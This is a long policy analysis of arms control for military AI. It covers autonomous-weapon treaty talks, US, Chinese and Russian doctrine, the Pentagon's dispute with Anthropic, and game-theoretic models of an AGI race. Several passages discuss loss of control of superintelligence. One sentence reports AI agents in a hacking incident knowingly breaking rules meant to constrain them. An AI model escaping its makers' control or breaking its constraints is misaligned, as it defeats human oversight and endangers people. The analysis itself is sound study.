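One serious argument against a treaty is that existing law is enough. International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take precautions. These duties apply whatever the weapon. If a drone cannot distinguish an ambulance from a troop carrier, a commander who sends it into a town with both is already breaking the law.

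Supporters of a treaty reply that the people who wrote these rules did not have automated targeting decisions in mind. The rules require someone to judge a particular attack. With an autonomous weapon, the commander has to make that judgement in advance, possibly without knowing what the weapon will find. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told NPR that the commander remains accountable and that nobody can hold a machine accountable. If the software makes a mistake the commander could not have foreseen, it may be hard to convict anyone. A treaty could require a commander to limit the area, the duration or the types of target, so that a court could check whether the commander had kept to those limits.

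Events in Geneva also weaken the argument that existing law is enough. The proposed text, as it stood on Friday afternoon, would mainly have specified and codified the law that Russia says is sufficient. A state that already accepts these duties should lose little by writing them down, but Russia still refused to negotiate. Russia could answer that a summary of the law tends to grow into new law, which was Türkiye's worry about the word "control". That is a much better reason to draft carefully than to refuse to negotiate at all.

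Opponents also say it is too early for a treaty, because nobody has agreed what an autonomous weapon is and the technology keeps changing. Defining these weapons is indeed difficult. Some air-defence systems have for decades been able to pick out and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves, and few governments want to ban them. A definition wide enough to include every drone that finds its own target may also include these systems.

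However, governments usually settle definitions by negotiating them, and the expert group had provisionally agreed on a description by the end of 2025. Meanwhile, Brazil's delegate told the conference that the weapons were "already in use". According to the Associated Press, activists say armed drones have struck targets independently in a few conflict zones, though armies have not yet deployed them widely. This may be the best time to negotiate, because there is some experience to learn from and few armies depend on the weapons yet. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on earlier weapons treaties, told *The Guardian* that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months.

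The claim that autonomy could save civilians is harder to dismiss, since a machine does not shoot out of fear or exhaustion. But it supports regulating how armies use the weapons rather than banning all of them, and many treaty supporters already want to ban some and regulate the rest. Hinds rejects the claim because she thinks letting an algorithm decide who dies crosses a moral line, however good the technology becomes. Her argument will not persuade people who judge weapons only by how many civilians they kill, and no test of accuracy can settle the disagreement.

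The remaining reason is that states fear their rivals would cheat. An army can remove the human from the decision to attack with a hidden software change, so a treaty might restrain only the states that least need restraining.

The objection that a treaty could not be verified is hard to reconcile with the claim that existing law is enough, since existing law has no inspectors for targeting software either. A government that trusts its rivals to follow unwritten limits has no obvious reason to think a written treaty would be worthless. The best reply is that a stricter rule makes an honest state give up more, so cheating by others does it more harm. Whether a state should accept the stricter rule anyway depends partly on what each army would gain from the weapons and partly on how much cheating others could detect.

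### Declarations without legal force

If the powers objected only to binding law, they should be more willing to sign non-binding texts, and for a while they were. In February 2023, about 60 governments, including the United States, endorsed a short "call to action" at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), hosted by the Netherlands. China also endorsed it, although news reports conflict on this.

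At the same summit, the United States launched its own Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Its commitments include reviewing new weapons for legality, having senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, training operators, testing systems thoroughly, and being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration does not prohibit any weapon or set up any means of verification, so a state can endorse it and still build any weapon it had planned.

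The REAIM summits continued, but the largest powers stopped endorsing their documents. At Seoul in 2024, about 60 governments, again including the United States, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", but China did not. In Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

So legal force cannot be the whole explanation. The American refusal in 2026 may reflect the Trump administration's general dislike of global rules on AI more than any particular military plan. That does not explain China's refusal in Seoul two years earlier. China may prefer UN forums, where it has more influence than at summits organised by American allies. Both governments may also have taken the texts more seriously as they became more specific, since others could cite them later, as they do the Lima statement.

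### A treaty without the great powers

Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the CCW. They could negotiate through the General Assembly, where a majority can decide, or call their own conference, as the supporters of the landmine ban did. Nobody could then spend a week disputing the agenda, and the text could keep the words "prohibitions and restrictions". States outside the CCW could also take part. Several of them were excluded from the negotiations at the Review Conference, which led to a protest in the chamber during which Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair.

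But such a treaty would bind only the states that joined, and Russia, the United States and Israel would probably stay out. Some diplomats therefore think even a weak process is worth keeping if it includes the main military powers. "We cannot leave the table with empty hands," said Frederico Meyer of Brazil, one of the seven countries leading the push for a binding protocol.

A treaty could still do some good even if only some countries joined. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for binding rules, told NPR that autonomous weapons are easy to buy or even build, including for criminal groups. If a hundred countries banned their manufacture and sale, there would be fewer places to get them, and a company that wanted customers in those countries might design its products to comply. But the treaty would not bind the powers that stayed out, so Russia could keep launching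 the V2U.

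## Do the powers' armed forces and laws match what their diplomats say?

There is no public case in which the United States, China or Russia gave up a military AI capability it wanted because it had promised another state to do so. This test is demanding, and secrecy makes it harder to pass, since a weapon that a government quietly decided not to build leaves little trace. But a rival has good reason to apply it, because a state's promise not to do something it never wanted to do tells others little about how it will behave when keeping its word means giving up something it wants.

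The evidence is uneven across the three countries. The American government publishes its main rule on autonomous weapons, debates it in Congress and has to defend some of its decisions in court. China publishes principles and shows hardware in parades, and much of what outsiders know about Russian drones comes from wreckage. More American failings are therefore on record, but this doesn't mean that the United States has more of them.

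### What the American rules allow

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target.

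Its main safeguard is a senior review, which an autonomous weapon must pass twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before the armed forces can field it, the vice chairman and the policy under secretary must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition. They must confirm, among other things, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon and that engineers have tested it in realistic conditions. The weapon must also keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator.

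Some of the definitions are strict. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes counts as autonomous, so an American drone with a "Terminator mode" like the one reported in Ukraine would need the review even if operators rarely used that mode. Sending a drone against a particular formation of tanks counts as selecting a target, but a drone sent to find any tank of a certain model is autonomous because its operator has not selected one.

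But the directive also leaves a lot out. It does not apply to cyber operations. Systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision need no senior review. The deputy secretary can waive the review for any weapon in cases of "urgent military need", although *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a legislative text in AGORA, would make notice of such waivers a requirement of federal law. Most importantly, the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Michael Horowitz, the official in charge, told reporters when the Pentagon revised it, according to Breaking Defense (2023). American policy therefore allows a drone that hunts and kills people by itself if the right officials approve it.

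Software that chooses targets but fires nothing may fall outside the directive. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, points out that people still apply the rule mainly to drones and munitions, though the software that commands them increasingly matters more. CSIS would extend the definition to any program that can select and engage targets without an operator, including one that directs other weapons. Under the usual reading, a weapon would count as semi-autonomous even if software found the target, ranked it and matched it to a missile, as long as someone pressed a button at the end.

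### Speed first

Since January 2026 the Trump administration has been loosening the policy around the directive. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for building an "AI-first" force. It treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment (AI that does not quite do what its users intend). Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that Hegseth also told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

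On 5 June Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a memorandum by Joe Biden. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting fast adoption first. Trump's memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, and three months later there seemed to be no public sign of a new version.

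The memorandum does require AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to correct it as needed. A swarm of drones that picks its own targets could meet that standard if a commander can watch the results and call it back. The memorandum also sets the goal of a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". A rival that reads this will doubt that Washington would accept a limit that took away that advantage.

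The Pentagon's budget shows the same pattern. The Pentagon set up its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with $225 million, according to CSIS, and requested about $54 billion for it for fiscal year 2027, some 240 times as much. Liang notes that in the same year's request, the Pentagon proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of its operational testing office, which is supposed to find out whether such weapons work as intended.

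On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. The command has a target date of 1 October 2027 and needs legislation (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months after the announcement, the team preparing it was already working to short deadlines (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

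Congress has pushed for stricter supervision of the weapons but has not opposed the weapons themselves. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law. It would also require ways for an operator to intervene, records of how a system selected its targets, and a register of failures and near misses. Most of this text came from Democrats, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and proposes a separate command for robotic systems. The House version leaves much more to the Pentagon's discretion.

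### The dispute with Anthropic

For a time, a clause in a supplier's contract was the firmest limit on one American use of AI. Anthropic, whose Claude models the Pentagon was using, would not allow them in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), but Anthropic refused to drop the two limits.

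The government did more than end the contract. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, Trump and Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk, ordered every federal agency to permanently stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two statutes, and the results conflict. In California, Judge Rita Lin sided with the company in March and permanently struck down the measures on 27 August. Her August ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), calls the government's record of reasons "slim". In Washington, a federal appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*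 (2026). It upheld that designation on 25 September. The majority found "ample support" for it, one judge dissented, and Anthropic was considering its options, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). That seems to be the latest ruling, and it leaves the company shut out of military contracts, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

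The Pentagon could object to the clause on the principle that elected governments, not companies, should decide how an army fights, so none of this proves that it wants to put Claude in an autonomous weapon. CSIS similarly argues that the government should own the software that will direct drones, so that a chief executive can't disable it. Trump's June memorandum made this general policy by requiring contracts to ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system on which American forces depend.

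Still, a foreign government hoping that American companies would restrain the American military should now expect less from them. Even Anthropic's victory in California would not have preserved its limits. The ruling protects a supplier from punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. However, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Lin left the Pentagon free to reject the company's terms and buy from someone else, so it can still get what it wants from a more willing supplier.

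### Human control of nuclear weapons

An American rule backed the Lima statement of 2024. The framework issued with Biden's memorandum on AI and national security forbade agencies to use AI to remove humans from steps critical to a president's nuclear decisions. Trump's memorandum rescinds Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which appears to include that framework. There is no public evidence that anyone in the administration wants a machine to launch missiles. A classified annex to the new memorandum may contain a similar rule, but Chinese officials, who could read the Biden framework, would not be able to read it.

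American law offers some support for what the country's diplomats say. In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated a policy, which is weaker than a prohibition, that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. The Senate committee's 2026 draft would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would still let AI help choose the targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid. The ban was not yet law in early December.

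### China

China's 2021 position paper on military AI urges states, especially major ones, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. It also calls for weapons to remain under human control, with people able to stop them at any time.

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) has been preparing for what it calls "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI and autonomous systems would be as central to fighting as computer networks are today. China's 2019 defence white paper described this kind of war as on the horizon. At the Communist Party's congress in October 2022, Xi called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities.

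The PLA's purchases fit the doctrine. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied 343 AI-related contracts that Chinese military units and defence companies published in 2020, which included purchases of autonomous vehicles and software for intelligence analysis, logistics and target recognition. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA displayed four-legged robots, large uncrewed submarines and drones built to fly alongside crewed fighters.

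It is hard to say whether any of this contradicts the position paper. An army can buy thousands of drones and still keep a person in charge of each attack, and a parade shows what a vehicle looks like but not what its software is allowed to do without an operator. The paper's narrower commitments would be easier to test if China published its rules for carrying them out, but it has published nothing comparable to Directive 3000.09. Outsiders therefore don't know who must approve a Chinese autonomous weapon, what tests it must pass or who can waive them.

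Such rules may well exist. The Party has always insisted on controlling the army and would not want to hand that control to a program. But foreign governments can't count on these rules, and they would probably not hear about a dispute over them. A Chinese AI company that refused the PLA's terms could hardly sue the military and win a public ruling that its reasons were weak.

### Russia, Ukraine and the Middle East

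Russia's conduct matches its statements more closely than one might expect, mainly because it has promised so little. Its defence ministry adopted a concept for AI weapons in 2022, under which people remain responsible for their use, and has since set up a branch of the armed forces for unmanned systems. Russia broke no promise by building its V2U drone, though an attack by the drone may violate the laws of war.

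Accounts differ on how autonomous these drones are. CSIS says in one place that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", though Russia has come closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. The two statements are compatible if the first refers to a machine that is given only a goal and then plans its route, navigates, finds a target and decides how to strike. A drone with much less autonomy can still kill someone no operator selected.

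The war in Ukraine gives both sides a strong reason to automate. CSIS estimates that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions. A single small attack drone typically needs a team of three to six people. Ukraine has partly addressed this problem with Delta, software that began in 2016 as volunteers' digital map of the front. It now combines drone video, satellite images and reports from civilians, and uses AI to analyse the video. Russian military writers have called Delta a clear Ukrainian advantage, and Russia is building an equivalent called Svod. Neither army could easily give up such software during the war, even if its diplomats signed an agreement to do so.

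The best-documented military uses of AI in the Middle East are in choosing targets. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told him they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants, described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that analysts examine each target independently.

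The United States used AI systems in its operations in Venezuela and Iran, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The rapid pace of the strikes on Iran does not show how long anyone spent on each target, since planners may have studied many of them for years before the war. But if the Israeli officers' account is right, an army can keep a human in the decision, as most governments say they want, and still let software make most of the decision.

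### Empty promises or narrow ones?

A pessimist would conclude that the promises are empty. The diplomats of all three powers talk about responsible use and human control, but their governments are buying autonomous systems as fast as they can, and the general statements have not visibly slowed any of them. The United States has also punished a company that tried to keep its product out of such systems.

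However, almost none of this conduct breaks a promise. Neither Russia nor the United States ever promised not to build autonomous weapons, and the ban that China supports covers weapons that hardly any army would want. There is no public evidence that the United States or China has broken the Lima statement by letting a machine decide to use a nuclear weapon. The Shenzhen understanding on "major" military operations is only weeks old. The American testing budget probably comes closest to a contradiction. Washington's own 2023 Political Declaration commits its signatories to test military AI thoroughly, which would be hard for the Pentagon to do after cutting its testing office by two-thirds.

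The promises are better described as narrow than empty. The governments appear to have kept their word on nuclear launch, but outsiders cannot inspect the software in a command bunker, and neither side is known to have wanted the forbidden capability. A rival therefore has some reason to feel reassured about nuclear launch, but no similar grounds for expecting restraint with drones, cyber weapons or targeting software, where the military advantages are large and the promises are vague or absent.

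Orders to the armed forces would be better evidence. The Shenzhen understanding would have begun to bind the people who operate the weapons if the Pentagon's overdue revision of Directive 3000.09 required a human decision before any major operation, or if China published a military regulation with the same requirement. A cancelled programme would be even stronger evidence.

### What a new leader can undo

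Even a rule that an army follows may not last. A deputy secretary of defence approved the current Directive 3000.09, and a successor can replace it without asking Congress. Biden's memorandum lasted less than two years before Trump rescinded it in a single sentence. The next president could reverse Trump's policy just as quickly, and might well restore some of the old limits, but a rival planning its forces ten years ahead can't rely on that.

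A statute is harder to remove than a directive because Congress has to agree to repeal it, so the Senate committee's draft would make American restraint more believable even where it only repeats what the directive already requires. Congress could still change its mind, and a president might claim that the commander in chief's powers override parts of the law in wartime.

Xi and Vladimir Putin could each change a military rule without leaving office, and no court or legislature could stop them, so their policies may be less durable than their more than a decade in power suggests. They could also make the change in secret. The White House posted Trump's order rescinding Biden's memorandum on its website, where Beijing could read it. If Xi had cancelled an order to the PLA like Biden's memorandum, Washington might not have known that the order ever existed.

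## Would mutual restraint serve each power's own interests?

A leader who could break a promise in secret may still keep it if breaking it would leave the country worse off. Whether it would depends on what a state gains by racing while its rival holds back, and on how sure it is that the rival is holding back. Game theorists put both into a table of payoffs, but analysts of AI disagree about which table describes the great powers.

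### Two games

Two rival states each choose whether to restrain themselves or race, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below show how well one state does in each case, and the same payoffs apply to its rival. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured such payoffs.

In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, the best outcome for both is that neither races.

| Trust dilemma | Rival restrains | Rival races |
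|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

If the rival restrains itself with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is at least as good as racing only if *p* is 2/3 or more. A state that puts the chance at 60 percent should race, although it would much rather that neither side did.

Now raise the reward for racing alone from 3 to 5, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

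| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 5 | 2 |

Racing is now worth 3*p* + 2, which is more than the 4*p* from restraint whatever the value of *p*. No level of trust makes restraint the better choice, because even a state that is certain of its rival's restraint gets 5 by racing and 4 by restraining.

Detection can change this. Suppose the rival shows restraint but will start racing if it detects a breach, in which case the cheating state gets 2 instead of 5. If the chance of detection is *d*, cheating is worth 5 − 3*d*, so it stops being better than mutual restraint once *d* reaches 1/3. At that point, a state would still have to be certain that its rival will show restraint. When *d* is 2/3, cheating is worth 3, as in the first table, so the trust dilemma returns and the state must again be two-thirds sure of its rival's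 restraint.

Detection also protects the state that keeps its word. If that state too would notice a breach two times out of three, and could still catch up, restraint alone would be worth 4/3 on average instead of 0, and the trust it needs would fall from 2/3 to 2/5. Being able to catch up is a large assumption, and it fails if a breakout wins the race outright.

Which game the states are in depends on the payoff for racing while the rival holds back, not on how dangerous the race is. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) inadvertently shows this. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches capable people at most mental tasks.) The paper starts from a prisoner's dilemma and halves the payoff for mutual racing because of the dangers of a race, but the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. It concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy only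 after it also lowers the payoff for racing alone to equal that for mutual restraint. Even then, racing is never worse than restraint in the paper's table, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival will race. The paper's case therefore depends on a further claim, that a state which holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

### The case that superintelligence is a trust dilemma

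In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to reach AGI first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against such a race from its supporters' own premises. It assumes that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, understand this, and care most about survival. It argues that, under these assumptions, a race would create three dangers.

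The first risk of racing to build superintelligence is war. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, China or Russia would have reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. Secrecy offers little protection, because rivals who can't steal the work have more reason to attack. If they can steal it, they keep pace and the American lead disappears.

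The second is loss of control. A system that could defeat any army could also defeat its makers. It would give a decisive lead only if its abilities grew very fast, which would leave its makers the least time to work out how to control it.

The third danger is that whoever controlled the system could use it against domestic opponents, so an American victory could end American democracy. Only leaders who value the limits on their own power would see this as a reason not to race. Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin or an ambitious American president might see it as a benefit.

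Because of these dangers, Katzke and Futerman put the value of mutual restraint at 10, against 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. (Their printed table appears to swap the payoffs for racing alone and restraint alone.) With those numbers, restraint is the better choice for a state that is more than about 11 percent sure its rival will also hold back. They conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

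The payoff of 2 for racing alone is the argument's weak point. A race is dangerous partly because having a rival close behind tempts both sides to skip safety work. A state whose rival had truly stopped could take its time, so racing alone might be much safer than racing together. Katzke and Futerman can answer that no state would race alone for long, since the rival would notice and steal the work or attack it. But then restraint depends on the rival's ability to respond, as it does for other promises that face a commitment problem.

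Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, leave the question open and work out what would settle it. In their model two countries develop AGI either at a normal pace or faster, with less attention to risk. The first to succeed gets *A* and the other gets *B*. A cautious country has a chance *x*, less than one half, of beating a hasty one, and haste by either costs both of them *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

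(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a trust dilemma when *c* is the larger. For example, if first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2 and a cautious country wins one time in four, haste gains 0.25 × 8 = 2. The countries can sustain restraint only if they put the shared danger above 2. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also from RAND, similarly finds that risks which build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

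### How bad would a catastrophe have to be?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) calculates when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. It assigns a value of 1 to a safe victory, 0 to defeat by a rival who takes everything, and −*C* to loss of control, which harms both states equally. If *C* is 2, loss of control is twice as far below defeat as victory is above it. In this model, a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control, while a state that pauses avoids that risk but is slower.

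Take two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with fairly little uncertainty about the technology. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning. If one races while the other pauses, the racer's chance rises to about 82 percent. The formulas then give two thresholds:

- Below a *C* of about 1.6, both states race whatever the other does.
- Between 1.6 and about 8.9, they are in a trust dilemma, and each should pause if it expects the other to pause.
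- Above 8.9, each should pause even if the other races.

The result changes if one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win nine times out of ten if both behaved alike. It should then pause, even against a racing rival, once *C* passes about 1. The state behind should keep racing until *C* reaches about 3.7, because racing against a leader who has paused raises its chance of winning from 10 to 33 percent. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "subversion". In the model, the state that is behind has the stronger temptation to cheat, whatever the character of its government. That state is China if the United States is ahead, but it would be the United States if the lead changed hands.

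Russia does not fit these two-player models well. It is unlikely to be among the first to build superintelligence, so it would give up little by promising not to. But it has the nuclear forces to threaten a project it feared.

The model's "pause" is also closer to a slow, careful contest than to a ban, because one of the two states still ends up building superintelligence safely and takes the whole prize. The model treats the choice as a single decision by two states that agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more states would make a moratorium harder to sustain. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, though the paper gives its formulas in full, so anyone can put in less favourable numbers.

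### How likely is loss of control, and do leaders believe in it?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates how likely a catastrophe must be for the race to become a trust dilemma, in which each power does best to hold back if the other does. If victory is *W* better than the status quo and loss of control is *D* worse, the chance of losing control must exceed *W*/(*W* + *D*). That threshold is 50 percent when *W* and *D* are equal, and 10 percent when *D* is nine times *W*.

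As the post points out, this threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose to the rival. But the fear of losing still matters, because it means restraint requires more trust. Suppose there is a 15 percent risk of a catastrophe nine times as bad as victory is good. If defeat is as bad as victory is good, a state has to be about 63 percent sure that its rival is restraining itself. If defeat is three times as bad, it has to be about 77 percent sure.

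Nobody knows the real probability. Roussel and colleagues based their 15 percent on surveys. In one from 2023, between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Median forecasts of outright extinction are closer to 5 percent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a hacking incident involving AI agents, which OpenAI and outside investigators wrote up in August 2026, as a sign that AI systems already knowingly break rules meant to constrain them. Such incidents are a reason to take loss of control more seriously, but they don't show how likely it is. Dung is an author of this paper, of *Against racing to AGI* and of the moratorium model, so the three are not independent support for restraint.

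A risk of 5 or 10 percent would be enough to justify restraint for a government that regards human extinction as far worse than defeat, but some governments may not see it that way. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who think in terms of the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" might accept a double-digit risk of losing control. A leader who thinks defeat is as bad as extinction has a *C* of zero in the moratorium model, and so races against an equal rival in a winner-takes-all contest.

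The evidence on whether leaders worry about AI risk is mixed. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, citing the declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and the safety institutes that governments set up afterwards. But much of the American record dates from the Biden administration, and Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend. The essay in *Qiushi* suggests that the Chinese Communist Party takes the danger seriously, but it doesn't say what the Party would give up to avoid it.

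A trust dilemma exists only if both governments believe in the danger. If only Beijing does, Washington races, and Beijing's best reply is to race as well. Each also needs to know that the other believes in it, which is why Abraham and colleagues stress common knowledge of the risks. Talks between scientists and officials could help even if they produced no limits.

### Would winning be decisive?

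In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon doubts that AGI would let one great power dominate another. A disarming first strike would have to destroy almost every enemy weapon on the first attempt, and no one could rehearse it under real conditions. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or move weapons at random. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a small nuclear device smuggled in with a shipment of drugs. Fearon therefore thinks the country that came second in the AGI race would still be too dangerous to invade.

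Fearon's argument weakens as the imagined AI becomes more capable, and he concedes that he has no good answer to one that could blackmail or brainwash the people in the chain of command. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a more modest case that does not depend on limits on what AI can do. If progress comes in many small steps, being one step ahead may not be enough to dominate a rival, and a rival that can steal models may never fall many steps behind.

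These doubts lower the reward for racing alone. In the moratorium model, cutting the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the first threshold between equals from about 1.6 to 0.8. But the doubts also weaken part of the case for restraint. If superintelligence would not overturn the nuclear balance, China has less reason to bomb a data centre, which reduces the first of the three dangers in *The Manhattan Trap*. The danger of losing control remains, because a system might escape its makers' control even if it could not give them victory over a nuclear power.

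Leaders' beliefs may matter more than whether Fearon is right. Karl Mueller, in the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, observes that even if a disarming strike were technically impossible, war could still break out if one government thought the other was about to manage one.

### Why a sensible government might race anyway

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that an arms control treaty on superintelligence would be extremely unstable. A government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that being months behind could mean being behind for good. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes him as writing that "'breakout' is too easy". It also quotes Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety advocates, who compares AI with nuclear weapons. A state can build a bomb and hold it as a threat without using it, but people who fear superintelligence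 think that building it is the same act as "firing" it. A state that kept to a treaty would have nothing ready to counter a rival that broke it.

The calculations above show that this doesn't rule out restraint if catastrophe is much worse than victory is good. Ash thinks it does, unless the chance of catastrophe is well over half. But he is right about how much misplaced trust can harm a state. The zero in both tables stands for the situation he describes, and the closer that situation comes to national ruin, the more certain a state must be before it holds back.

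Timing strengthens Aschenbrenner's point. Abraham and colleagues also studied a version in which the two countries choose repeatedly until one of them reaches AGI. While success in any given round is unlikely, the steady returns from careful development can outweigh a quick gain from cheating. As AGI gets closer, the prize for reaching it counts for more, and those returns do less to deter cheating. A pact would therefore become harder to keep as it came to seem more urgent.

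Ordinary rivalry also discourages restraint. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, observe that Washington and Beijing both recognise the risks of advanced AI, but each worries that restraint would give the other an advantage. Kritski and Almeida hope that fear of disaster will lead the two powers to agree on limits, but the fear of falling behind is just as real and more familiar to defence ministries.

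Domestic politics can make a race rational for leaders even when it is bad for their country. Rendall and colleagues report that much of the lobbying behind talk of a race comes from American technology companies, which have a commercial interest in fewer rules. American presidents serve four-year terms, so one who slows a popular industry risks losing votes at the next election for a benefit that may arrive much later. But voters may not punish restraint. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64 percent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe.

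The case for racing also depends on the belief that the other side is racing, which is far from clear. Rendall and colleagues find that China's public statements and behaviour do not clearly suggest that it wants to reach superintelligence first. They add that Washington's repeated loosening of chip export controls does not look like the policy of a government determined to win. In 2025, however, the head of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. This is a company's plan rather than a state programme, but an American official who has to guess may well assume the worst. If Chinese officials do the same, both countries will end up in a race that neither had planned.

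Sarah Kreps offers a different reason not to slow down. In her chapter of a collection with colleagues, she argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when each side must guess what the other can do, and that a faster, more open race would shorten that period. Miles Brundage replies in the next chapter that speed is itself the danger, because it makes developers cut corners on safety. Kreps's proposal also depends on openness, but countries in a race tend to hide their work.

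In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States prepare to withstand whatever a rival's AI can do, rather than try to win the race or limit it. This has a clear advantage when nobody knows which table applies, because a country that is hard to hurt loses less if its trust turns out to be misplaced and leaves its rival less to gain by racing alone.

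### Battlefield AI and nuclear launch

Arguments about superintelligence do not apply to drones and targeting software. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing how AI models handle strategic dilemmas, presents autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma between two rival states. In the scenario, a verified limit would preserve parity and reduce the risk of accidental escalation, but each defence minister would do best by building drones while the other side held back. The scenario is invented, so it isn't evidence of what ministers want, but it fits what armies have done in Ukraine.

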